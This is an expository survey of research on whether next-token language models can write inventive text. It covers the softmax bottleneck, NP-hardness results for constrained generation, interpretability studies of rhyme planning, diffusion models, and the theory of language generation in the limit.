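Real parallelograms are only approximate, which loosens the limit by an amount that depends on the size of the error. In one of Chang and McCallum's worked cases, the logits of "woman" and "king" can add up to at most 0.2 more than those of "man" and "queen". This raises the highest probability that two equally likely words can each have from 25% to only about 26%. The difference is larger in GPT-2's predictions for the jester sentence. The probabilities of "woman" and "king" multiply to 0.035 and those of "man" and "queen" to 0.003, so the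 sums of their logits differ by about 2.5. The equation therefore did not strictly bind the model in this sentence, and part of its mistake may lie in the context vector it had learned to produce. Chang and McCallum note that a model may fail to learn the best context vector even when one exists.

The problem matters most when two words with little in common fit equally well, as often happens in puns. A copywriter could finish "The boat shop is having a summer" with either "sale" or "sail", and another word whose vector is close to both would spoil the joke. However, the equation causes trouble only if two other tokens have vectors with the same sum as those for "sale" and "sail". Gender and royalty vary systematically across many English words, which is why "queen" and "man" complete the parallelogram. No similar pattern connects a discount with a piece of canvas, so there is little reason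 to expect the same interference. The copywriter also needs only one of the two words, and a probability of 25% is enough for that.

Chang and McCallum improved on the mixture of softmaxes by building its context vectors from several positions and layers of the network, and by using different context vectors for different parts of the vocabulary. When they added this to GPT-2, perplexity improved about twice as much as with the original mixture, and the gains were largest in ambiguous contexts. This is good evidence that relying on a single context vector makes GPT-2's predictions worse, but weaker evidence about current models, which have longer vectors and far more training.

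### How many of the likeliest tokens a model can get right

A perfect distribution would give the correct probability to every token in the vocabulary, including tens of thousands that nobody would write at that point. Getting the most likely tokens right is much easier. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) prove that vectors of two numbers are enough to put the right token first in every context and give it the right probability to any desired precision, for any vocabulary size.

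Placing the token vectors around a circle shows why. A context vector that points straight at one of them has a larger inner product with it than with any other. Lengthening the context vector raises that token's probability towards 1, and shortening it lowers the probability towards an equal share for all tokens, so any value in between can be reached by choosing the length. "Healer" could never be the most probable token in the one-number model because its vector lay between two others, but no point on a circle lies on the straight line between two others.

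The circle also shows why two numbers are not enough to write well. After the most likely token, the next most likely are always its neighbours on the circle, whether or not they suit the sentence. This model would do well if it always picked the top token, but if it sampled from its probabilities, it would often produce an irrelevant neighbour.

In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) prove that even an output layer with random token vectors can give accurate probabilities for the m most likely tokens, where m can be rather large. They support this with tests on random and trained layers, and also derive an upper limit on how many probabilities any trained layer can specify. The guarantee covers inventive words only if they rank among the top m. At most a hundred tokens can have a probability of 1% or more, so a word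 as likely as "landlord" in "Time is a landlord" is always among the top hundred. A word that good writers would choose once in a million times could rank far lower, and the guarantee might not cover it.

A small experiment in the forum post *neural networks learn bloom filters* suggests how short vectors can do this. A tiny network was trained to give high probability to a chosen set of tokens from a vocabulary much larger than its hidden layer. It learned to give each token a code, which is a small set of positions to switch on. To select several tokens, it switched on all the positions in their codes, and the output layer then scored each token by how much of its code was on. When the codes are scattered, the selected tokens rarely switch on the whole code of an unwanted token.

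The same picture explains the trouble with the jester. Suppose the code for "king" is royal and male, and the code for "woman" is common and female. Selecting both words switches on all four features, including those for "queen" (royal and female) and "man" (common and male). Shared features help a model apply what it learns about one word to others, but they also cause this kind of confusion. Giving each word some positions of its own would reduce it, and the gap in GPT-2's figures suggests that real vectors contain something similar.

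### What real text seems to require

None of these proofs shows how high a rank real language needs. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024), which Godey co-wrote, investigates this experimentally. The researchers trained new output layers of restricted rank on context vectors from large trained models. Prediction became noticeably worse only when the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of the model's size. This suggests that the bottleneck hurts small models and matters much less for those with vectors of several thousand numbers. But the measure is an average over all tokens, and most tokens in ordinary prose are not hard choices between unrelated words, so a loss confined to rare, inventive positions would hardly show.

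Izzo (2026) tested Yang and colleagues' hypothesis more directly in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*. When a string of tokens occurs many times in the training data, the frequencies of the tokens that follow it form its empirical next-token distribution, which training pushes a model to match. Izzo computed this distribution for about 84,000 strings of different lengths and frequencies from the Pile, the training text of the Pythia models. He then looked for the best approximation to all these distributions using vectors of 2,560 numbers, the length used in the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. He let the context vectors take any values, so the bottleneck was the only restriction.

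The approximation fitted the counts far better than any of the trained models, including the largest, which has 12 billion parameters. At least for these strings, the output layer could represent much better predictions than the networks made. Izzo concludes that the high-rank hypothesis fails on his sample. This is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem concerns an exact match and he measured how close an approximation can come.

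Izzo's sample of 84,000 strings is tiny compared with the roughly 300 billion predictions a Pythia model makes in training, and a table with fewer rows is easier to fit. However, the counts for those strings draw on about 254 billion occurrences in the text. Izzo leaves open whether the result would hold for many more strings. His approximation also didn't involve training a network, so it shows only that suitable vectors exist, not that a model could compute them from unfamiliar text.

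Izzo also found that the models had particular trouble with common strings that many different tokens can follow, which is where a writer has the most freedom. Since the low-rank approximation did so well on the sample as a whole, the rest of the network and its training are likelier causes than the output layer.

### Which distributions a prompt can produce

Another approach is to choose a distribution and then search for a prompt that makes a model produce it. Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) did this in *Distribution Prompting* with four models, from GPT-2 to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, without changing the models' parameters. One version of the search allowed only prompts made of real tokens, while another allowed any vectors, including ones that match no token, and usually came closer to the target. The researchers measured the remaining gap by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average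 extra surprisal from using one distribution when another is correct.

The difficulty of approximating a target depended on its entropy, which is its average surprisal. Targets with very low or very high entropy were easy to approximate, and those in the middle were hardest. Softmax can easily produce both extremes, because a long context vector pointing towards one token makes that token almost certain, and a vector near zero makes all tokens about equally likely. A target with moderate entropy can require specific probabilities for many specific tokens. Difficulty rose and fell in the same way for networks with random parameters, so training on text cannot be the cause.

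Expressive writing needs some freedom of choice without chaos, so this result could be a problem for it, but the distributions that real models have trouble producing are mostly ones no writer would want. Wang and colleagues built their basic targets from random logits, so a target might spread its probability over hundreds of unrelated word fragments, which no sentence requires. When they concentrated much of the probability on a few tokens, as language models usually do, targets of the same entropy became easier to produce. Distributions that a language model had produced were easier still, even when that model used a different vocabulary. A failed search is also inconclusive, because a better search might have found a prompt that worked.

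Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, looked beyond the next token. Each row of their table is an opening, and the columns hold the model's logits at the end of many possible continuations. They used up to 10,000 openings and 10,000 continuations, and usually kept only the 50 most likely next tokens after each continuation. For OLMo-7b, an open model with 7 billion parameters, they approximated such tables with matrices of rank 5 to 500. The error fell as the rank rose, following a power law, and the pattern was much the same in tables with up to sixteen times fewer entries.

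This low rank does not follow from the softmax bottleneck, which limits only the logits for a single next token. It is not built into the architecture either, because it was absent when training began and emerged early in training. A natural interpretation is that the openings people write differ in a limited number of ways that matter for what comes next, and that models learn these. It is also possible that models simplify, treating openings as alike when a careful writer would not. The tables do not show which explanation is right, because every number in them comes from a model. To find out, researchers would need to compare the part that the approximation misses with human writing.

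### The cost in training

Godey and Artzi accept that models can represent the most important probabilities despite the bottleneck, but argue that it mainly harms learning. After each prediction, the training program calculates a correction to the logit of every token in the vocabulary, roughly the predicted probability minus the observed frequency. These corrections must pass back through the output layer to reach the rest of the network, and the layer compresses them into D numbers.

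Across five families of models, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, Godey and Artzi found that the part of the correction lost in this compression has 95–99% of the full correction's norm, or length. Because the lost and surviving parts are at right angles, the surviving part has about 14–31% of the original length, by Pythagoras' theorem. It still points in a helpful direction, but they found that corrections made through the context vectors reduced the models' errors far less than equally large changes made directly to the logits.

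They then trained eight models with about 2 billion parameters each. All eight had the same main network, with vectors of 4,096 numbers, but the rank of the output layer ranged from 32 to 4,096. The rank-4,096 model reached the rank-32 model's final error with a sixteenth as much text. Nobody would build a large model with a rank of 32, so the increase from 2,048 to 4,096 is more relevant to real systems. It still raised the average benchmark score by 0.55 points.

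A second experiment separates what a model can represent from what it can learn. Godey and Artzi invented a language in which every text is a single symbol repeated. They prove that a suitable model can predict it almost perfectly, even with a vocabulary of 131,072 symbols. They then trained a small model with vectors of 576 numbers on versions of this language with increasingly large vocabularies. With 16,384 symbols, the model repeated the symbol it was given. With 32,768, it began to insert wrong ones. With 131,072, training failed at every learning rate they tried, although each symbol appeared about 300 times in the training text.

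All symbols are equally common in this artificial language, whereas a few thousand words make up most of ordinary text, and current assistants can repeat a word. Still, the experiment shows that training may not find good probabilities even when they provably exist. This gives critics a more promising argument than the original theorem does, but the argument is about efficiency. Developers can offset slower learning with more text and computation, at least for patterns that occur often enough.

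Model designers can also change the output layer. Mixtures of softmaxes raise the rank, but Godey and Artzi show that training corrections must still pass through D numbers on their way back. *MultiHashFormer* (Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras, 2026) replaces the single choice among all tokens with a short series of choices that spell out a token's code. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, its models with about a billion parameters scored around 35%, against 30% for a standard design. At 100 million parameters, though, a standard model with extra layers did slightly better on the same test.

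In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), Godey and Artzi add a second way to predict the next token, which is to point to an earlier position in the text and copy the token there. About 60% of the tokens in a popular training collection already appear within the preceding few thousand tokens. At 1.7 billion parameters, their models reached the final error of ordinary ones 1.25 to 2 times faster, depending on the design of the main network, and were also better at predicting tokens they did not copy. Such a model could point to both "woman" and "king" in the jester's sentence without raising the probability of "queen". Copying would not help with the boat shop sentence, because neither "sale" nor "sail" appears earlier in it.

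## Writing from left to right when the whole text must fit together

A rhyme restricts the words before it as well as the rhyming word. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a second line that starts "His hunger was like a starving" can end with "rabbit". A line that starts "He washed it, peeled it and boiled it in" has no good rhyme left, although every word in it was a sensible choice. Metre works the same way, since a poet who has used nine syllables of a ten-syllable line can only finish with a one-syllable word. The set-up of a joke has to suit the punchline, and a novelist has to plant the clues to a twist many chapters before it.

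A language model adds tokens at the end and normally never changes earlier ones. It could still write a text that fits together if it had the correct probabilities, because by the chain rule, the correct probability of a next token already takes into account every text that could follow it. In a distribution of good couplets, "washed" gets a low probability because few good couplets continue that way. The only remaining objection is that a network may not be able to compute these probabilities.

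### Texts that are easy to check but hard to continue

For some distributions of text, no network of reasonable size can compute the right probability for every next token. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* for models that do a polynomial amount of work per token, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the text's length, such as its square. Transformers are such models. The result holds even if the number of parameters also grows polynomially with the text's length, and however much data and computation go into finding the parameters.

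The proof uses texts that consist of a logic puzzle followed by its solution. The puzzle is a formula such as "(A or not B) and (B or C)", and the solution is a string of 1s and 0s, for true and false, that makes the formula true. Lin and colleagues give every correct pair of puzzle and solution a weight that depends only on its length, and every other text a weight of zero. The weight of a finished text is quick to compute, because checking a solution only requires substituting the values into the formula.

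The model runs into trouble right after the puzzle, when it has to give a probability to the first digit of the solution. Any formula F can be turned into a new one, "not A, or F", with A as its first variable. The new formula always has a solution, since setting A to 0 makes it true. It has a solution that begins with 1 only if F can be made true. The correct probability for that 1 could therefore be used to determine whether F has a solution. This is the satisfiability problem, which is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.

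The theorem rests on the assumption that no polynomial-time method can solve all NP problems, even with a crib sheet of polynomial size for each input length (written NP ⊄ P/poly). A trained model's parameters are such a crib sheet. The assumption is somewhat stronger than the conjecture that P does not equal NP. Nobody has proved either, but most computer scientists believe both.

The limit also applies to approximate probabilities. Lin and colleagues show that for some distributions, no model within these bounds can estimate every next-token probability to within a constant factor, however large, even if every string has a positive probability. They also show that a softmax model must rank some wrong solutions at least as high as some correct texts. But the theorem is about texts that get longer without limit. For any fixed length, a large enough lookup table could hold every answer, so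 the theorem doesn't identify a length at which any existing model must fail.

Lin and colleagues describe two ways to avoid the limit. One is an energy-based model, which scores each complete text and doesn't have to supply next-token probabilities. It can handle the puzzles easily by checking the solution, but sampling a text from it may be very slow. In their experiments, they multiplied an ordinary model's probability for a text by a learned correction for the whole text. This slightly improved predictions for both types of network and all three text collections they tried.

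A latent-variable model first writes a hidden text and then the visible one. It can choose a solution first and then write a formula that the solution satisfies, so every formula it produces this way is solvable, and it never has to solve one. Generating text remains easy, but computing the probability of a visible text becomes hard because many hidden texts could have led to it. Lin and colleagues prove that hidden tokens add no power if they come after the visible text.

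### Asking for a fixed length or metre

Users often ask for a line of exactly twelve syllables or a sentence that ends with a certain word. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) studies two ways to meet such a request exactly. One is to search for the most probable complete text that satisfies the request. The other, called conditioning, is to sample from the model's distribution after restricting it to texts that satisfy the request and rescaling their probabilities to sum to one.

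The proof turns a formula into a small language model. Suppose the formula is "A or B", which is false only when both variables are 0. The model writes two random digits, one for each variable. If they make the formula true, it ends the text. Otherwise, it adds one of two filler tokens, x or y, with equal probability, and then ends the text.

| Complete text | Formula | Probability |
|---|---|---|
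| 0 1 end | true | 1/4 |
| 1 0 end | true | 1/4 |
| 1 1 end | true | 1/4 |
| 0 0 x end | false | 1/8 |
| 0 0 y end | false | 1/8 |

Each next-token probability is easy to compute, but the most probable complete texts are exactly the solutions of the formula. These are easy to see when there are two variables, but with 300 variables there are 2³⁰⁰ possible strings of digits. A program that always found the most probable text would solve every formula that has a solution, so finding that text is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

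Conditioning on length is harder still. In the example, the texts of exactly three tokens, counting the end symbol, have a total probability of 3/4, because three of the four pairs of digits satisfy the formula. Computing that total for a larger formula amounts to counting its solutions, so the task is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. Conditioning on metre is no easier, because if every token has one syllable, fixing the number of syllables also fixes the length.

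The same example shows why a program that writes from left to right would need this total. If a user asks for three tokens, each of the three valid texts should have a probability of 1/3. The first digit should be 1 two-thirds of the time, because two of the valid texts start with 1. A simpler program might keep the model's original probabilities and only block choices that lead to a dead end. It would start with 0 half the time and then have to write 1, so "0 1" would appear in half of its texts and the other two in a quarter each. All the texts would be valid but in the wrong proportions, which is the hidden bias in Pachet and Roy's title. In a poem, this program would too often choose openings that leave only one ending, even if that ending is weak.

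A program could also draw whole texts from the model until one fits. If the number of attempts is unlimited, this method produces fitting texts in exactly the same relative proportions as the model does, although Pachet and Roy list it among the approximate methods. But it may take very long. If one draft in a million fits a difficult verse form, the program needs a million drafts on average.

Some requests are easy to meet. A model can continue any given opening exactly. For Markov models, in which the next token depends only on a fixed number of preceding tokens, efficient methods can enforce a given length and many other patterns. Filling a gap between a given beginning and a given end is as hard as fixing the length.

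Pachet and Roy connect their results with familiar failures, such as a line that is one syllable too long or a rhyme that is only approximate. These failures are consistent with the theorems, but a model that miscounts syllables would make the same mistakes. The theorems' hard cases have a logic puzzle built into the model's probabilities, and there is no reason to think that English verse contains one.

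Both papers prove worst-case results, which show that some cases are intractable but not that typical ones are. Lin and colleagues leave open whether most sets of texts that are easy to check cause the problem. Writers also don't need exact conditioning. A poet looking for a twelve-syllable line wants one good line and doesn't care whether she would have written each possible line with the right frequency. She has even less use for the most probable line, which is by definition the least surprising. People write good sonnets, although nobody supposes that they can solve arbitrary logic puzzles in their heads, so writing a sonnet cannot require the ability that these theorems deny to language models.

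### Jokes that need the punchline first

A task can be easy to compute and still hard to learn. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows this problem in tasks that require looking only two tokens ahead. One example that motivated these tasks is the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline connects shoes with spies, so whoever invents the joke has to think of the punchline before writing the question.

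Nagarajan and colleagues reduced this to a task with abstract symbols. Each "parent" symbol has a set of "children", and every training example consists of two children followed by the parent they share. The model has to infer the families from these examples and then produce new triples. In a second task, it has to name three points that are all connected to one another in a network it knows only from examples. In two further tasks, inspired by designing puzzles and plots, it has to produce a jumbled list of links that can be rearranged into a circle or a line.

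They score a model by the share of its outputs that are valid, absent from the training data and different from one another. If 60 of 100 outputs are valid, but 20 of those are copies of training examples and 10 of the rest are repeats, the score is 30%.

Next-token training teaches the model little about planning ahead on these tasks, because the model always sees the real text so far. When it has to predict the parent, both children are already in the text, so it only has to recall which parent they share. It gets little practice at choosing a parent first and then finding two children to match. Putting the parent first in the training examples should make the task easier, because each token then follows from the earlier ones by a simple rule. But some of the tasks have no convenient order, since every part depends on all the others.

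The researchers compared ordinary next-token training with teacherless training, in which the model predicts several upcoming tokens without seeing the real ones in between. On all four tasks, a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters scored higher after teacherless training and copied fewer training examples. Diffusion models, which do not write strictly from left to right, also did better than models trained on next-token prediction.

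Another experiment put the randomness in the input. In seed-conditioning, each training example begins with an unrelated random string, and the user supplies a new one for each output. Models trained this way gave varied and original answers even when they always picked the most likely next token. They did about as well as models that sampled at a raised temperature, and in some conditions better. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that without a seed, the model has to compute an average next-word distribution over many possible jokes at once. A seed may let it select one joke first. If so, the random string works like the hidden text in a latent-variable model.

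These results show that next-token training can learn such tasks, but inefficiently. Nagarajan himself makes this distinction, contrasting these tasks with a path-finding task he and Bachmann designed earlier, on which next-token training fails unless it has exponential amounts of data or computation. The new tasks leave out nearly everything that makes a joke funny, but they are still good evidence for critics because they isolate a skill that wordplay needs and that the usual training method teaches poorly. However, the models in these tests had to produce the joke immediately, while an assistant can be given room to think first.

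### Reasoning before the answer

Many current assistants write out their reasoning before they answer, often where the user can't see it. In Lin and colleagues' terms, this reasoning is a latent variable, and they mention an early version of the technique called "self-talk". Although an assistant still produces one token after another, it can write the punchline "sneakers" in its reasoning, note that the word fits both shoes and spies, and only then compose the joke's question.

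The reasoning can also contain drafts. A model can write a stanza, notice that the third line doesn't scan, and try again before showing the user anything. It still generates all of this text from left to right, but the poem can take shape in a different order. Drafting suits verse because a line is much easier to check than to find, though it only helps a model that can tell a bad line from a good one.

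Hidden text adds the most power when the model can choose its own material, for example when it picks a solution and then writes a puzzle to match. If the user supplies the puzzle, the model can reason only after seeing it, and a polynomial number of reasoning tokens allows only a polynomial amount of computation. Under the same assumption as before, no such model can solve every puzzle. Most requests for a poem or story give the writer a lot of freedom, so they are closer to the easier case.

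### Whether models choose a rhyme in advance

A model might also plan without writing anything down. At every token, the network computes long vectors of internal activity, which could carry information about a word several tokens ahead.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such plans in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. The model completed the couplet about the carrot with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers used a second network to break the model's activity into features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison.

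To test whether these features mattered, Lindsey and colleagues changed them. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote lines that built up to "habit" instead. In a sample of 25 other poems, they added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended with that word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their tools may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

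Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic later found the same plan in a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, as they describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They trained one network to translate an internal vector into English and another to turn the English back into a vector. In the description of the vector at the line break, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", then used the edited description to alter the vector. This worked about half the time, giving lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The new line no longer rhymes with "grab it", which suggests that the vector held a particular word and not just a sound. The altered poems are better evidence than the descriptions, which can contain false details, though some of the other lines were odd.

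Results for open models are more mixed. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) distinguish forward planning, in which a model represents a later word or rhyme before reaching it, from backward planning, in which the model uses that representation to choose the words in between. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, they computed the average difference between a model's internal vectors at the ends of lines with one rhyme and at the ends of lines with the other. Adding this difference at the end of a first line usually made the second line end with the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed without this change.

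To test for backward planning, researchers removed the first line and the final rhyming word, then asked the model to finish what was left. One line, written to rhyme with "brick", began "And stood for years, enduring every". If the model adds "trick" without having seen "brick", the earlier words must have been leading to that rhyme. All 23 models produced the intended rhyme more often than expected by chance.

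*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) reports a stricter test of Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The largest model completed about 60% of couplets with a full rhyme. When the researchers steered it towards a different rhyme, it reached the new one about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. The models seemed to generate most of the second line independently of its ending. Near the end, they took the rhyme sound from the first line.

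The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Maar and colleagues' test would also detect a plan that began only two or three words before the rhyme. In one Gemma model, they found that the parts of the network that carry the rhyme forward usually affect the line only near its end. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found signs of planning over short phrases, such as writing "in the" to prepare for "night". They also found signs of it in grammar, where a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose "an" because "accountant" will follow. The smallest models always chose "a", while the largest got over 80% of the "an" cases right.

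*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) studied models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, the vector at the line break contained information about the coming rhyme. But when Ma and Rui replaced that vector with one from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, up to 63% of the time. The others still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line. A model can therefore contain information about later text without using it. In ordinary prose, Ma and Rui could not predict the word eight tokens ahead from the vectors any better than from general word frequencies.

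In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) found no sign of a plan at the line break in still smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. He inserted a new rhyme word there, and in 703 of 720 lines it became the line's first word and left the rhyme unchanged. He applies this result only to models of this size and to the tools he used, and doesn't take it as a refutation of the finding for Claude. His tools could also have missed a plan stored in a form they don't detect.

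These experiments show that a system which writes one token at a time can prepare for a later one, though many open models do so only a little. Choosing a rhyme at the last moment works when English offers plenty of rhymes, but it fails when the right word needs earlier words to lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning. If a model predicts "a" where the training text has "an", it still makes its next prediction from the text's "an", so the mistake doesn't affect what follows. Reinforcement learning, in which a model continues its own text and developers reward the result, might teach it to plan more. Maar and colleagues found stronger planning in models with post-training than in their base versions, which fits this idea but doesn't identify which kind of post-training is responsible.

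### Text diffusion

A diffusion language model starts with masked or random tokens in every position of a block of text and improves them over several passes, instead of writing the block from left to right. It can choose a rhyme before the words that lead up to it, and some designs can also revise words they have already chosen. Because the rough versions come before the finished text, diffusion resembles the latent-variable models that aren't subject to the limit in Lin and colleagues' theorem.

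Earlier studies estimated that diffusion models need 16 to 23 times as much training computation as left-to-right models to predict text equally well. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) substantially lowers the 16-fold estimate. It also cites studies in which diffusion models eventually overtook left-to-right models when text was scarce and both were trained repeatedly on the same data.

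Developers can avoid much of the training by converting an existing model. Google converted a Gemma 4 model into DiffusionGemma, an experimental open model announced in June 2026 as up to four times faster than usual (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026, *DiffusionGemma*). The conversion used less than a tenth as many training tokens as the original model (Thakoor, 2026, *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*). DiffusionGemma refines blocks of 256 tokens and produces about 1,500 tokens per second on a single high-end chip. It can still reason before answering, and it can write from left to right with only a small loss of quality.

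Other models add numerical noise to the token vectors and remove it gradually. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (Mardani, 2026) presents versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters that are competitive with other diffusion models and left-to-right models in mathematics and programming. Google DeepMind researcher Dieleman writes in *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026) that this approach is making a comeback after methods that work directly on tokens dominated for a few years.

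Developers of these models mainly report gains in speed and competitive results in mathematics and code, which are little evidence of whether the models write better verse or jokes. Block size also limits how much diffusion can help with longer texts. A sonnet fits into 256 tokens, so a model like DiffusionGemma can work on all fourteen lines together. But a twist in a novel is many blocks away from the clue that sets it up, so the model still needs a plan to connect them.

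## Learning a whole language from examples without making errors

A language model is trained on a finite amount of text, and most of what it later writes is not in that text. A finite set of examples cannot determine which other sentences belong to a language. A system that learns only from examples might have to choose between making errors and staying close to those examples. Computer scientists have studied versions of this problem since the 1960s, and since 2024 they have studied it for the task language models perform.

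### Naming a language and generating from it

In 1967, Mark Gold described a game between an adversary and a learner. A language in this game is a set of strings, such as all the grammatical sentences of English. Both players know a possibly infinite list of candidate languages. The adversary secretly picks one and shows its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string appears eventually. After each string, the learner names a candidate, and it wins if every answer is correct from some point on. Nobody tells the learner whether an answer is right, and it never sees a string marked as wrong.

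Gold proved that no learner can always identify the correct language from examples, even if the candidates are only the regular languages, which a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. Dana Angluin later worked out exactly which lists of candidates a learner can learn from, and few interesting ones qualify. Some linguists took these results as support for the view that children need innate constraints to learn a grammar.

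Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept the adversary but replaced the learner with a generator, which produces a string at each step instead of naming the language. The generator wins if, from some point on, every string it produces is in the language and not among the examples shown so far. They assumed every candidate language is infinite, since the generator would otherwise run out of new strings. They proved that one algorithm wins for every list of candidates, however complicated the languages are.

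### One missing number

An example with numbers instead of sentences shows how the two tasks differ. The candidates are the set of all natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) and every set that leaves out exactly one of them. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) analyses a version that includes the negative integers.

A generator can output the smallest number that neither player has used. If the language contains every number, the generator never makes an error. If only 7 is missing, it outputs 7 within its first eight turns and never repeats it, so it makes one error. It gets no feedback about this error, so it doesn't learn from it.

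Naming the language is impossible, because any finite sample leaves out infinitely many numbers. If 7 is missing from the first million examples, the adversary may still show it later. To defeat a learner, the adversary holds back 0 and shows the other numbers in order until the learner answers "all numbers except 0". The learner has to give this answer eventually, since it might be true. The adversary then shows 0, holds back the smallest number it has not yet shown, and continues with the others until the learner names that one as missing. If this continues forever, every number appears, so the true language is the set of all numbers, but the learner has given infinitely many wrong answers.

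### Why generation always succeeds

For other lists, a generator can fail if it uses the first candidate that contains all the examples so far and moves down the list whenever an example rules that candidate out. A candidate listed before the true language may contain the whole true language plus some extra strings. No example will ever rule that candidate out, so the generator may go on producing the extra strings forever.

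Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this by preferring smaller candidates. They call a candidate critical if it contains all the examples so far and is a subset of every candidate earlier on the list that also contains them. After t examples, their algorithm takes the last critical candidate among the first t and outputs a new string from it.

The true language eventually becomes critical and stays so. Any earlier candidate that does not contain the whole true language is missing at least one of its strings, and is ruled out once the adversary shows that string, as it eventually must. Only finitely many candidates come earlier, so all the unsuitable ones are eventually ruled out. From then on, any critical candidate further down the list is a subset of the true language, so all its strings are valid. The algorithm can therefore generate valid strings without ever identifying which critical candidate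 is the true language.

This caution can make the output very narrow, because the algorithm may keep moving to smaller and smaller parts of the language. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical English generator that never makes an error and wins the game, even though it only writes that it is good, adding one more "very" each time.

### When full breadth is possible

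Kleinberg and Mullainathan described this as a tension between validity, which means producing only strings of the language, and breadth, which means covering its full range. They left open whether a better algorithm could achieve both.

Later researchers made the question precise by considering everything a generator could write if it stopped learning at a given step. A generator has exact breadth if, from some step on, this set contains all the unseen strings of the true language and nothing else. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proved that a large class of generators, including every system that writes one token at a time, can achieve exact breadth only for lists of languages on which a learner could also name the true one. The result holds whether the examples are chosen at random or by an adversary. *On Characterizations for Language Generation*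 (2024), by the same three researchers, extended the adversarial result to all generators.

Exact breadth is therefore impossible in the example of the missing number. A weaker standard, approximate breadth, lets the generator leave out finitely many strings. The generator can easily meet this standard here by producing, after t examples, every unseen number greater than t. Once t has passed the missing number, everything it produces is valid, and it omits only finitely many numbers.

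For some lists, even approximate breadth is impossible. One such list contains the set of all integers and, for each integer, the set of that integer and everything above it. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the generator stops offering negative numbers, which it must do in case the language starts at 0. The adversary then shows −1 and continues upwards until the generator stops offering numbers below −1, and so on. Every integer eventually appears, but at infinitely many steps the generator leaves out infinitely many of them. Charikar and Pabbaraju use this list to prove that a similar standard, which also counts the generator's earlier output, is unattainable. Valid generation is trivial here, because the generator can always output a number larger than any it has seen.

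Taken literally, these definitions mean that a language model can generate any string to which it gives positive probability. An ordinary softmax model gives every string positive probability, so it has complete breadth but never becomes valid, even if it makes an error only once in a billion texts. Discarding unlikely tokens before sampling can remove errors, but it also removes some valid strings. The theorems rule out a perfect boundary between valid and invalid strings, but they don't establish how much probability a model must give to invalid strings.

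Kalavasis and colleagues also showed that exact breadth is possible for every list of candidates if the learner sees strings marked as outside the language as well as examples from it. They suggest that post-training, which marks some answers as bad, could therefore reduce errors without narrowing the output. However, their proof assumes an unlimited supply of marked strings, while human raters judge a small sample and often reject answers that are good English. In practice, post-training can also make a model's output less varied.

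### Measuring breadth by density

A generator that omits infinitely many strings may still cover most of a language. To measure coverage, Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei put the language's strings in a fixed order, such as from most to least important, and calculate what fraction of the first n strings the generator produces before the adversary shows them. The lower density is the lowest value that this fraction keeps coming close to as n grows. Among the natural numbers, the even numbers have a lower density of 1/2 and the powers of ten have a lower density of 0.

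On some lists, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm has a density of 0. Kleinberg and Wei first found an algorithm that guarantees a density of 1/8 on every list, then raised the guarantee to 1/2 in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025). No algorithm can guarantee more, because the adversary can always show the earliest unused string and so take about half of every opening stretch of the language, even if the generator knows the language.

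The limit of 1/2 arises because each player produces one string per turn. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) note that the benchmark for a generator with C outputs per example is C/(C + 1), or 90% for nine outputs. Cai and colleagues show that random choices raise the guarantee from 1/2 to 1 − 1/e, about 63%, if the adversary must fix its order in advance. They also show that one generator can meet the guarantee for several orders of importance at once, which matters because different readers value different texts.

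If the adversary shows only a part of the language whose lower density is α, the 2025 algorithm still guarantees an output density of α/2. This setting is closer to real training, where most valid sentences never appear in the text.

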